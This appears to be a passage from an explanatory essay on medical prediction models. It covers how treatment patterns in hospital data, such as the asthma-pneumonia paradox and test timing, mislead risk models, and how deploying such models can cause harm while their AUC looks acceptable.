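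Other traces faded over the years. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though one at 80 remained. Urea nitrogen had a much smaller effect in the newest release than in the oldest, which the researchers attribute to better treatment protocols. If they are right, a model can go out of date because care improved, even if the diseases themselves have not changed.

The evidence that treatment causes these patterns is that its use rises at about the reading where risk falls. That is more than a plausible explanation, and more than anyone has for asthma in the pneumonia data, but it isn't proof. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing cause would take prospective studies. Sparse data are a particular worry at extreme readings, which few patients have. All three releases come from one hospital, so their agreement about sodium may be partly due to the hospital keeping the same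 practices. The four MIMIC examples that Lengerich and colleagues discuss don't establish how common such patterns are elsewhere.

### Test orders as predictors

Researchers have better counts for another trace of doctors' behaviour, the decision to order a test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, merely having the test on record predicted who would be alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Having the test was associated with lower survival for 211 of these tests and higher survival for 22, including cholesterol tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

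The time of a test could predict survival better than its result. Of patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 p.m., the figure was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 a.m. test is a sign that a doctor was worried, whatever the result. Survival differed even more with the time between tests. It was 78.9% after a normal count taken within a day of the previous test, but above 95% after an abnormal count taken at least a year after the previous test.

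Agniel and colleagues then compared simple models that used either the result of a test or its timing. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of those tests. The models were deliberately crude, with one kind of test at a time, so these figures don't measure how much a full risk model relies on timing. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, and whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of the link between the hour of a test and survival.

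Unlike the care in the asthma explanation, a 4 a.m. blood test does not itself protect the patient, but its timing reflects a doctor's suspicion that something is wrong. Nobody would cancel the test to improve the patient's chances, but a model that relies on its timing would start to fail if the hospital began testing every patient at 4 a.m.

Even the choice of patients can introduce the same signal. Researchers often keep only patients with enough data to analyse, which selects for sicker people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia. Patients in a severely ill category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

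Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a modern model could perform using only doctors' actions. They used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their neural network received each patient's demographic and admission details and all the hospital's charges from the first calendar day. The charges showed that a doctor had ordered a blood test or given a drug, but the data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

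They compared its discrimination with published models that used full medical records.

| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models that score about this well may be "looking over" the clinician's shoulder. In their example, a doctor orders a test because she suspects a serious condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high-risk.

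The comparison is loose. The full-record models came from two hospitals and different patients, and some of the charge-based predictions had only minutes of data because the patient arrived just before midnight. More importantly, two models can reach similar scores using different information, so the result does not prove that the full-record models relied on doctors' actions. It does show that a model can score high without any measurements of the patient's body. The gap of 0.06 for deaths is also not trivial, and the measurements probably account for some of it.

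*Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) analysed a sample representing 88,875 American hospital stays in 2017. Its best model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.887. Removing two inputs, do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care, lowered the AUC to 0.811. Both inputs record a judgement that the patient may be dying, and the researchers warn against reading them as causes of death.

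They also found that difficulty swallowing was associated with 43% lower odds of death. They suggest that staff may intervene early and watch these patients closely when they eat, which would make this pattern similar to the asthma rule. But their regression also adjusted for malnutrition and for pneumonia from inhaled food, two of the main ways difficulty swallowing kills people. As with smoking in the covid-19 model, this adjustment could hide much of the harm, and care might explain little of the apparent protection.

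Removing traces of testing is harder than deleting two columns. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model for cancer patients. Doctors order tests for these patients when they suspect a problem, and they test sicker patients more often. The developers use a separate model to fill in missing results before making a prediction. They acknowledge that some information about which tests doctors ordered still reaches the predictive model, and they ran control analyses to measure how much it contributes.

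### Did intensive care protect the asthma patients?

No one has tested the intensive care explanation on the 1980s patients, but later studies can at least show whether the asthma pattern recurs and which explanations fit it.

The association between asthma and lower risk recurs in hospital data, sometimes very strongly. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (Zein, Love and Erzurum, 2017) examined people in American hospitals with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. According to Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017), the main sample had 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without. The odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for patients with asthma, after adjusting for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses. The study excluded anyone who had ever smoked, so that lung damage from smoking would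 not be mistaken for asthma.

Smaller studies are less clear. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over 12 years and found similar death rates with and without asthma, but only 139 patients had asthma. For covid-19, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies with 10,136 patients. The odds of death were 13% lower with asthma, with a margin of error from 32% lower to 10% higher.

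The evidence gives little support to intensive care as a general explanation. In the large American sample, patients with asthma had about 20% lower odds of going to intensive care than other patients. *Rates and risk factors associated with hospitalization for pneumonia with ICU admission* covered adults in hospital with pneumonia between 2006 and 2010 and found the same pattern in those under 75. These figures come from two decades after the pneumonia project's records, and hospital practice may have changed in between. The study closest in time to those records, *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011), covered cases in Rochester, Minnesota, from 1964 to 1983. It found no significant difference in intensive care use, but it included only 11 asthma patients, so it was unlikely to detect one.

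*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. This result isn't decisive against the intensive care account, even though admission to intensive care can't explain a difference between patients who were all admitted. If doctors admit asthma patients as a precaution, the asthma patients in the unit will be less ill on average, and one would expect a gap like this.

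The asthma rule in the pneumonia data might arise because people with asthma are younger or less ill when they reach hospital. In the study by Terraneo and colleagues, patients with asthma were younger, with an average age of 57 against 66 for the others, and had milder pneumonia. Age is a weak explanation for the rule, though, because the 20% estimate already adjusts for it. Severity is harder to rule out. *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* reports that people with asthma were three times as likely to go into hospital with pneumonia, which may be because they catch it more often or because doctors admit them with milder cases.

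The most direct test of these rival explanations comes from a study of influenza. In *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2012) studied 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 pandemic. A severe outcome, defined as death or admission to intensive or high-dependency care, occurred in 11.2% of patients with asthma and 19.8% of the others. Sending asthma patients straight to intensive care would have raised their figure, so such a policy can't explain why they looked safer here.

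They were also at least as ill on arrival. More of them had severe breathing difficulty (68% against 35%), more needed oxygen (36% against 26%), and about 17% of each group had pneumonia. Adjusting for age barely changed the result.

Adjusting for two other factors did weaken the association. About half of the asthma patients were already using inhaled steroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways, compared with 4.5% of the others. The asthma patients were also more likely to reach hospital within four days of their first symptoms (66% against 53%). Before any adjustment, the odds of a severe outcome were 49% lower with asthma. After adjusting for both factors, they were 27% lower, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Myles and colleagues say that steroids and earlier admission explained the association. That somewhat overstates the result, since about half of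 the association (on the log-odds scale) remained, and they knew the time to admission for only 71% of patients.

Treatment in hospital also differed, with doctors giving steroid tablets or injections to 46% of the asthma patients and 11% of the others. Among patients with asthma, steroids were associated with 64% lower odds of a severe outcome. Among the others, the odds were about three and a half times higher for those who received steroids, probably in part because doctors reserved them for the sickest. An American study of the same pandemic, *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, also found that patients with asthma received steroids more often (61% against 29%). The two groups were about equally likely to receive antiviral drugs. A treatment explanation could therefore be right even if intensive care contributed little.

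The case for inhaled steroids is mixed. Myles and colleagues found no benefit from them in people without asthma. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* followed 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic lung conditions. Those who used inhaled steroids were about twice as likely to go into hospital. Steroid use had no clear link with death, but only ten patients died.

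Zein and Erzurum's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* proposes a biological explanation that requires no difference in care. Asthma keeps parts of the immune system unusually active, which they think may help the body clear bacteria faster. In their data, the benefit also appeared for urinary and skin infections, where special care for the lungs seems less relevant. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) adds that people with other allergic conditions had a similar advantage. The mouse experiment in *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* gives the idea some support.

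The pattern could also come from how staff record diagnoses in these hospital records. They may be less likely to write down asthma or an allergy when a patient has many more serious problems. Mild conditions would then look protective for every kind of infection, even if neither treatment nor the immune system protected these patients.

The explanations have different implications for a patient with asthma who is sent home from hospital. An early start on antibiotics, a more active immune system or an inhaler already in use would still help, but the patient would lose close monitoring and steroid injections. The evidence favours some mixture of these explanations over intensive care alone, but most of it comes from other decades, and the best of it concerns a different disease. The pneumonia project's database held more than 250 items of clinical information per patient, including history,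 examination findings, blood tests and X-rays. Lengerich and colleagues describe it without mentioning treatments, so even the full records might not be enough to decide between the explanations.

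## How acting on a prediction can remove what made it true

Suppose a hospital adopts the rule "send home anyone whose predicted risk of death is below 6%". In the invented example of 10,000 pneumonia patients, the model predicts a 5% risk for each patient with asthma and a 10% risk for everyone else. Both figures are correct for patients who get the usual hospital care. Under the rule, the hospital sends home all 1,000 asthma patients and admits the other 9,000.

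At home, 20% of the 1,000 asthma patients die, which is 200 deaths instead of 50. The other 9,000 patients get the same care as before, and 900 of them still die. The hospital avoids 1,000 admissions, but total deaths rise by 150, from 950 to 1,100.

The reasoning behind this result has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The group's observed risk is low.
2. The hospital withdraws care from patients whose predicted risk is low.
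3. That care is what made the group's observed risk low.
4. So withdrawing the care raises the group's risk.

If the hospital's records cover enough patients, they can show that the group's observed risk is low. The hospital will withdraw care only if the group's predicted risk falls below the threshold and doctors follow the advice. Withdrawing that care raises the group's risk only if the care was protecting them.

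The records alone cannot establish that care caused the low risk, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. The evidence has to come from medical knowledge or other data, and it is mixed for real pneumonia patients with asthma.

The size of the harm follows from a short formula. If n patients go home who would otherwise have been in hospital, then

extra deaths = n × (their average risk at home − their average risk in hospital).

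For the asthma group, this is 1,000 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 150. The model's accuracy is not in the formula and matters only because the predictions determine who goes home.

### When no harm follows

The harm is small if the care had little effect. Suppose the asthma patients had a low death rate mainly because they were less ill, and 6% of them would die at home. The rule would then cause 10 extra deaths instead of 150. If their risk at home were also 5%, the rule would free 1,000 hospital beds without causing extra deaths. That was the goal of the pneumonia project for patients with mild infections.

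The group may also never cross the threshold. With a 4% cut-off, the hospital in the example would admit all its asthma patients, however misleading the pattern in its model. The clinicians in the pneumonia project wanted a strict cut-off.

A strict cut-off gives only partial protection, because real models combine many findings and some members of a group will fall below almost any threshold. Lengerich and colleagues, for example, estimated a 20% reduction in the odds of death for asthma. With that reduction, a patient whose other findings imply a 7% risk gets a prediction of 5.7%, which is below a 6% threshold. The asthma term changes the decision for patients whose other findings put them between 6% and about 7.4%. Asthma patients whose other findings already put them below 6% would be sent home anyway, and they too may be in more danger there than the model predicts.

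Doctors can overrule the advice. If they did so for half the asthma patients in the example, there would still be 75 extra deaths. They would probably catch many of these cases, though fewer if the misleading pattern were in a blood test. People who feel free to ignore advice may also ignore good advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool for choosing the employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

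Finally, a hospital might use the predictions only to add care, such as extra nursing for patients above 6%. The asthma patients would miss the extra nursing but keep the care that protects them, so their risk would stay at 5%. The harm could return if the extra nurses came from the asthma patients' ward. Adding care can also make a prediction less true. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the aim of predicting a medical condition is often to prevent it. If the model rates a patient as high-risk and the patient survives because doctors then watch them closely, that counts as an error in the model's record, even though the prediction helped prevent the death.

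### A wrong question or a dangerous pattern?

Lasko and colleagues think the mistake was using the model's answer about hospital care to answer a question about care at home, and that the model itself was not at fault. They call the question about home care causal and say that a purely predictive model was never designed to answer it.

They therefore object to how Caruana and colleagues responded to the asthma pattern in 2015. In their account, the researchers changed the weight for asthma, and any others that seemed counterintuitive, when they should have pointed out that the original assumption about home care had failed. An edited model may not predict risk correctly in either setting. In the invented example, raising the predicted risk for asthma patients from 5% to 12% would make the prediction wrong for patients in hospital and leave it too low for patients at home.

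According to Caruana and colleagues, the 1990s team treated such patterns as a danger inside the model, to be found before anyone relied on it. There is a good case for this view too, because the team built its models to help decide whom to admit, so a doctor who used one for that purpose would hardly have been misusing it. Also, a figure such as "5% risk of death" doesn't include the condition "if you admit this patient" unless someone adds it.

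The mismatch between the questions also applies to every patient in the data, including the many for whom the choice between hospital and home would have made little difference. A doctor therefore can't use it to identify which patients are in danger. The asthma rule did point to a particular group, and Lasko and colleagues themselves credit the readable 2015 model with exposing cases where the assumption failed.

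Lasko and colleagues are right about the cause, which determines what can fix the problem. Fitting the hospital's records better would bring a model's estimate closer to 5% but no closer to 20%. They go further than the evidence when they say that asthma patients are "of course" much less likely to survive at home, because nobody has measured that difference for these patients. But even if the two estimates turned out to be close, they would still answer different questions.

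The search for dangerous patterns also remains necessary under their diagnosis. The project's assumption about home care is least safe for the patients whom the hospital helps most, and a team with only hospital data needs some way to find those patients.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met a similar problem with the large statistical models they used both to forecast the economy over the next few quarters and to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) acknowledged that the short-term forecasts were good, but argued that their success was no evidence that the simulations were right, because the relationships in the economy would change when the policy did. This objection would apply even to a model that had captured the old relationships perfectly.

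His best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. In past data, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment and high output. Many models implied that a government could therefore permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas built a small model to show how the pattern could be real and the policy could still fail. Sellers in many separate markets each see the price of their own goods. When it rises, they can't tell whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are going up. They produce more when the price is higher than they expected, since part of the surprise may reflect real demand. Averaged over all markets, output is

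y = y* + θβ(Δp − π).

Here y* is normal output, Δp is actual inflation and π is the inflation people expect. The number β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own goods have become more valuable, and θ is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to their own market.

An economist who plots output against inflation will find a stable upward slope of θβ as long as expected inflation stays the same. Suppose people expect 2% inflation and θβ is 0.5. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation. A government that sees this pattern might aim for 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero and output returns to normal, but inflation stays at 4%.

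The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model,

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. A more erratic policy increases σ², so sellers put less of any surprise down to their own market and respond less to it.

Lucas observed that the estimated curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way but missed the unfavourable shift it led to. Keynesian economists later questioned how much of the 1970s rise in both inflation and unemployment his argument explained.

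Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas examined estimates of how a tax credit affects business investment, which assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. He compared this with a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Firms have more reason to invest quickly when a credit will soon end, and he calculated that introducing the temporary credit would raise their desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent one would. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would probably lower the figure somewhat.

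The comparison with asthma is limited because Lucas's sellers change their behaviour when they expect a different policy, whereas a patient's lungs respond to the treatment and not to the hospital's admission rules. An asthma patient who goes home faces a 20% risk whether the hospital sends home one such patient or a thousand. A new admission policy changes the share of patients who receive each kind of care, but not the risk under each kind. This makes the medical problem easier in principle, because an estimate of the risk at home would remain correct when the policy changed.

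Liu and colleagues argue that models trained on all past cases together, regardless of how each was handled, are brittle when the mix of interventions changes, while models that estimate the outcome under each intervention are more robust. They cite Koepke and Robinson's work on "zombie predictions" in American courts. Reforms to bail and support for defendants can reduce the risk of rearrest, but a model trained on older records will continue to predict the old, higher risk.

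### Retraining on the results

In the asthma example, the model's own predictions change the care patients receive, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeating process in which people fit a model and use it, which changes the data they will judge it on. This change can make a prediction self-fulfilling, but here it makes the prediction of low risk self-defeating.

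Retraining the model on newer records would not fix the problem. After a year in which the hospital sent asthma patients home, 20% of them would have died, so the new model would predict 20%. The hospital would then admit them all, and their death rate would fall to 5%. The next model would predict 5%, and the hospital would send them home again. Annual deaths would alternate between 950 and 1,100, even though each model would be correct about the year its data came from.

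Perdomo and colleagues introduced a formal account of such cycles in 2020. Its central quantity is performative risk, which *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) writes in a form that simplifies to

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y) | do(θ)].

This is the average error ℓ between the predictions Ŷ and the outcomes Y when people use the model θ. The "do" marks an action, so the outcomes include the effects of using the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those outcomes produces the same model. The hospital with the 6% threshold has no stable model, because predicting less than 6% for the asthma group leads to a death rate of 20%, and predicting 6% or more leads to 5%.

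The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised an older version of this puzzle when he argued that a forecast published with enough authority changes the economy and so invalidates itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts three other scholars' reply that a forecast can match the outcome it causes as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The 6% threshold breaks that condition, because a tiny change in the prediction moves everyone from hospital to home.

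Suppose instead that doctors use the prediction as loose guidance. They send home all the asthma patients at a predicted risk of 0%, none at 30%, and a steadily shrinking share in between. If the model predicts a risk of r percent, the group's death rate in percent is 20 − r/2, which equals the prediction when r is 13.3. A hospital that starts with a prediction of 5% and retrains each year would see death rates of 17.5%, 11.3% and 14.4% in the first three years, then settle near 13.3%. The model's prediction would then match the death rate that its use produces, but 133 of the 1,000 asthma patients would die, compared with 50 if the hospital admitted them all.

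Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from the best available, even when the only goal is to minimise prediction error after deployment. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

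The model's predictions could be right on average even if acting on them caused deaths. For example, it could give a random one in fifteen of the asthma patients a risk just under the 6% threshold, and the rest a risk just over it. The patients under the threshold would go home. The group's death rate would then be 6%, which matches the average prediction but includes ten extra deaths.

Performative risk also doesn't compare using a model with using none, which is the comparison that matters most to the asthma patients. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case without a model, so their framework cannot define the effect of introducing one. In the invented hospital, that effect is the 150 deaths in the first year.

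### High risk and high benefit

Even a correct estimate of a patient's risk without treatment can be a poor guide to who should get care. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible needs to know how much each patient would benefit from care, and the patients at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most.

Suppose the example also includes 1,000 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 60% would die if sent home and 59% if admitted, and the hospital has only 1,000 beds. If it admits the patients with the highest untreated risk, it takes the cancer patients and saves 10 lives. If it admits those who would benefit most, it takes the asthma patients and saves 150.

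Liu and colleagues write the two policies as different thresholds. With death as the outcome, and Y^0 and Y^1 again standing for a patient's outcomes without and with treatment, a hospital that goes by risk treats patients when

E[Y^0 | x] > t,

and one that goes by benefit treats them when

E[Y^0 − Y^1 | x] > t.

They use two examples to show when prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because they already know what an umbrella does and carrying it will not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. The same is true of hospital admission. Some social programmes may be closer to the umbrella example. If cash payments to people in Los Angeles who are likely to become homeless nearly always work, it is enough to predict who will need one.

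Companies often use a model to find the customers most likely to leave and then send them offers. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested the difference between risk and benefit in two field experiments, to find out whether these are the right customers to target. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*, 2023).

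Ascarza used the results to estimate how much the offer changed each kind of customer's chance of leaving, and compared ways of choosing whom to contact. Choosing customers by their response to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

An offer meant to keep customers can cause more of them to leave overall. In the field experiment in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Within three months, 10% of those customers had left, compared with 6% of customers who received no recommendation. Even a perfect prediction of who would leave without a recommendation could not have revealed this effect. The company discovered it by making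 the recommendation to some customers and not others. That kind of experiment is easy to run with text messages, but withholding hospital beds from some patients would be much harder to justify.

Public services also have to choose between selecting people by their risk and by how much a service would help them. An American programme scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment and training services. Liu and colleagues report that a 2003 study by Black and colleagues improved on earlier prediction models, but found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Predicting claim length more accurately would therefore not have been enough to direct the services to the people who gained most from them.

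Risk scores can also partly indicate who will benefit from an intervention. Cook County, Illinois, used them to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision was somewhat better at preventing missed court dates among higher-risk defendants. But the effects differed considerably by race and were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants, so the scores were an incomplete guide to who would benefit.

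There are still reasons to prioritize people by untreated risk. Liu and colleagues note that a society may want to help the people in greatest need first, even if others would gain more. Benefit is also much harder to estimate because it is the difference between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and only one of those can be observed. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) cites evidence that risk-based policies can be competitive with benefit-based ones when risk and benefit are strongly correlated, or when there are too few cases to estimate benefit well. On real patient records, though, the methods compared in the paper chose substantially different patients for treatment.

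In the original example, without the cancer patients, the asthma group has both the higher untreated risk and the greater benefit from treatment. A hospital short of beds could have used either measure to admit the asthma patients first, whereas ranking by observed risk would have put them last.

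## What accuracy on past cases does and does not show

Before a hospital adopts a prediction model, someone usually checks its accuracy on patients left out of the training data. In the pneumonia study, the test patients were treated under the same policy as the training patients. If intensive care protected the asthma patients in the training set, it also protected those in the test set, so a prediction of low risk for them would have come true.

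A test like this even rewards the misleading pattern. In the invented hospital, 5% of the 1,000 asthma patients died and 10% of the 9,000 others. A model that uses only asthma makes two predictions, 5% and 10%, and the AUC of a model with only two predictions is a simple average:

AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of patients who died that the model had given the higher prediction. It is 94.7%, because 900 of the 950 patients who died had no asthma. Specificity is the share of survivors that the model had given the lower prediction. It is 10.5%, because 950 of the 9,050 survivors had asthma. The AUC is therefore 0.526, which is only slightly better than guessing because the model uses only whether a patient has asthma.

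If a clinician objects and the team reverses the ranking so that asthma counts as dangerous, the AUC on the test set falls to 0.474, even though this is the right order for patients at home. Deleting asthma from the model gives an AUC of 0.5. Calibration also looks worse, since a model that gave asthma patients their correct home risk of 20% would seem to greatly overestimate their risk when only 5% of them died. A team that picks the version with the best test score will therefore pick the most dangerous one for deciding whom to send home.

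A larger test set from the same hospital would not help. Testing at other hospitals, known as external validation, would not help either if their doctors treat asthma patients in the same way. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, nevertheless calls external validation the minimum bar for credibility.

A good test score on new patients is evidence that the model's patterns are not accidents of sampling, and that its predictions will hold as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. But a hospital adopts a recommendation rule in order to treat some patients differently, so the predictions may no longer hold once the rule is in use.

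### Harm that raises the AUC

Measuring accuracy again once the model is in use can fail to catch the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise a hospital to give it to fewer people. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, reasoning that the side effects are easier to justify for them. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model correctly gives them a lower chance of survival, and the hospital stops treating them.

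But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing ones don't respond at all. The hospital keeps treating the patients who gain nothing and withdraws treatment from those it was helping.

Consider a hypothetical hospital with 500 patients with each kind of tumour. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. While the hospital treats everyone, 500 of the 1,000 patients survive and the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model and stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, the AUC rises to 0.71, meaning the model ranks patients better, but only 400 survive.

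The patients with slow-growing tumours survive at the same rate as before, while fewer of the others survive. A larger share of the survivors therefore comes from the group with higher predicted survival, and a larger share of the deaths comes from the group with lower predicted survival. These shares are the model's sensitivity and specificity for predicting survival, so both go up.

To say when this happens, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model f that doctors use with a threshold λ, treating the patients for whom f(x) is above λ. Write π₀ for the past treatment policy and π_f for the new one. They call the model and its threshold self-fulfilling if

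AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀),

that is, if discrimination stays the same or improves when doctors follow the model. They call the model harmful to a group if that group does worse under π_f than it did under π₀.

This is an unusual meaning of "self-fulfilling". *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy more conventionally, as a prediction that comes true because people find it credible and act on it in a situation where their actions matter. Under the AUC definition, a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling, and so is one that helps the patients it favours live longer.

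The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The past policy treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. So only one group's treatment changes. The change harms that group if it removes a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts.

If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC rises or stays the same, because the new policy treats the group with the higher prediction. Either that group has just gained the treatment, which raises its outcome rate further, or the other group has just lost it, which lowers its rate. Either change widens the gap between the groups. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the AUC falls.

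None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on past cases. Under the same conditions, a model with an excellent AUC before deployment can do the same harm as one with a poor AUC.

### Reading harm from a change in AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn their results into a table for working out afterward whether a deployment did harm. Using it requires knowing whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, what the past policy was, and whether the AUC rose or fell.

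| Predicted outcome | New policy | Past policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat those likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | Treat those likely to do well | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat those at high risk | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
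| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat those at high risk | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The bottom row covers a more familiar use of prediction, in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, fewer of those people have heart attacks, so they become harder to tell apart from the low-risk group and the AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model because of this decline would lose a useful model.

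Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect to see how much AUC could change. Their main results include only settings where treatment was beneficial on average. Even in these settings, some deployments caused harm while AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. These cases did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups, and they also occurred when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other.

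The simulations show that the problem can arise with ordinary numbers. Because the researchers chose the range of settings, the simulations can't show how often it arises in hospitals. As a real example of the kind of practice that worries them, the researchers cite small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, but they present no evidence that this has harmed anyone.

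The table also has limited practical use, because few hospitals have treated either everyone or no one, and real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking a model that someone has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed a problem that the AUC did not show. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but after deployment only 20% did. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, following it made no difference to the predicted outcome in either group.

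For the proof, let μ₀(x) be how often the outcome occurred in group x under the past policy, and μ_f(x) how often it occurs under the new one.

1. The model gives the two groups different predictions, so calibration before deployment means that each group's prediction equals its past rate: f(x) = μ₀(x).
2. Calibration after deployment means that the same prediction equals the new rate: f(x) = μ_f(x).
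3. The two rates are therefore equal, and μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = 0.
4. Let π₀(x) and π_f(x) be 1 if the policy treats group x and 0 if it does not. The difference between the rates is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment:

μ_f(x) − μ₀(x) = (π_f(x) − π₀(x)) · E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | x].

5. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome in that group.

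A model that stays calibrated after deployment can still be useful for making treatment decisions, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. A treatment that has no effect on one outcome can still be expensive or cause side effects. The pneumonia project aimed to find patients who would survive just as often at home. If it had succeeded, its model would have stayed calibrated, and the hospital would have saved a great deal of money and spared many people an unnecessary stay. If doctors used a radiotherapy model to withdraw treatment only from patients with slow-growing tumours, the model would also stay calibrated, and those patients would avoid the side effects.

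Continued calibration is therefore the desired result for a model meant to identify care that patients can safely do without. If patients do worse than predicted after losing the care, and nothing else has changed, the care was protecting them.

### The asthma model after deployment

In the asthma example, unlike the radiotherapy example, acting on the prediction makes the model look worse. After the hospital sends the 1,000 asthma patients home, they account for 200 of the 1,100 deaths. Sensitivity falls to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%, and specificity to 800 out of 8,900, or 9.0%. The AUC drops from 0.53 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Anyone monitoring the AUC would see the drop, but the year's figures would already include 150 extra deaths.

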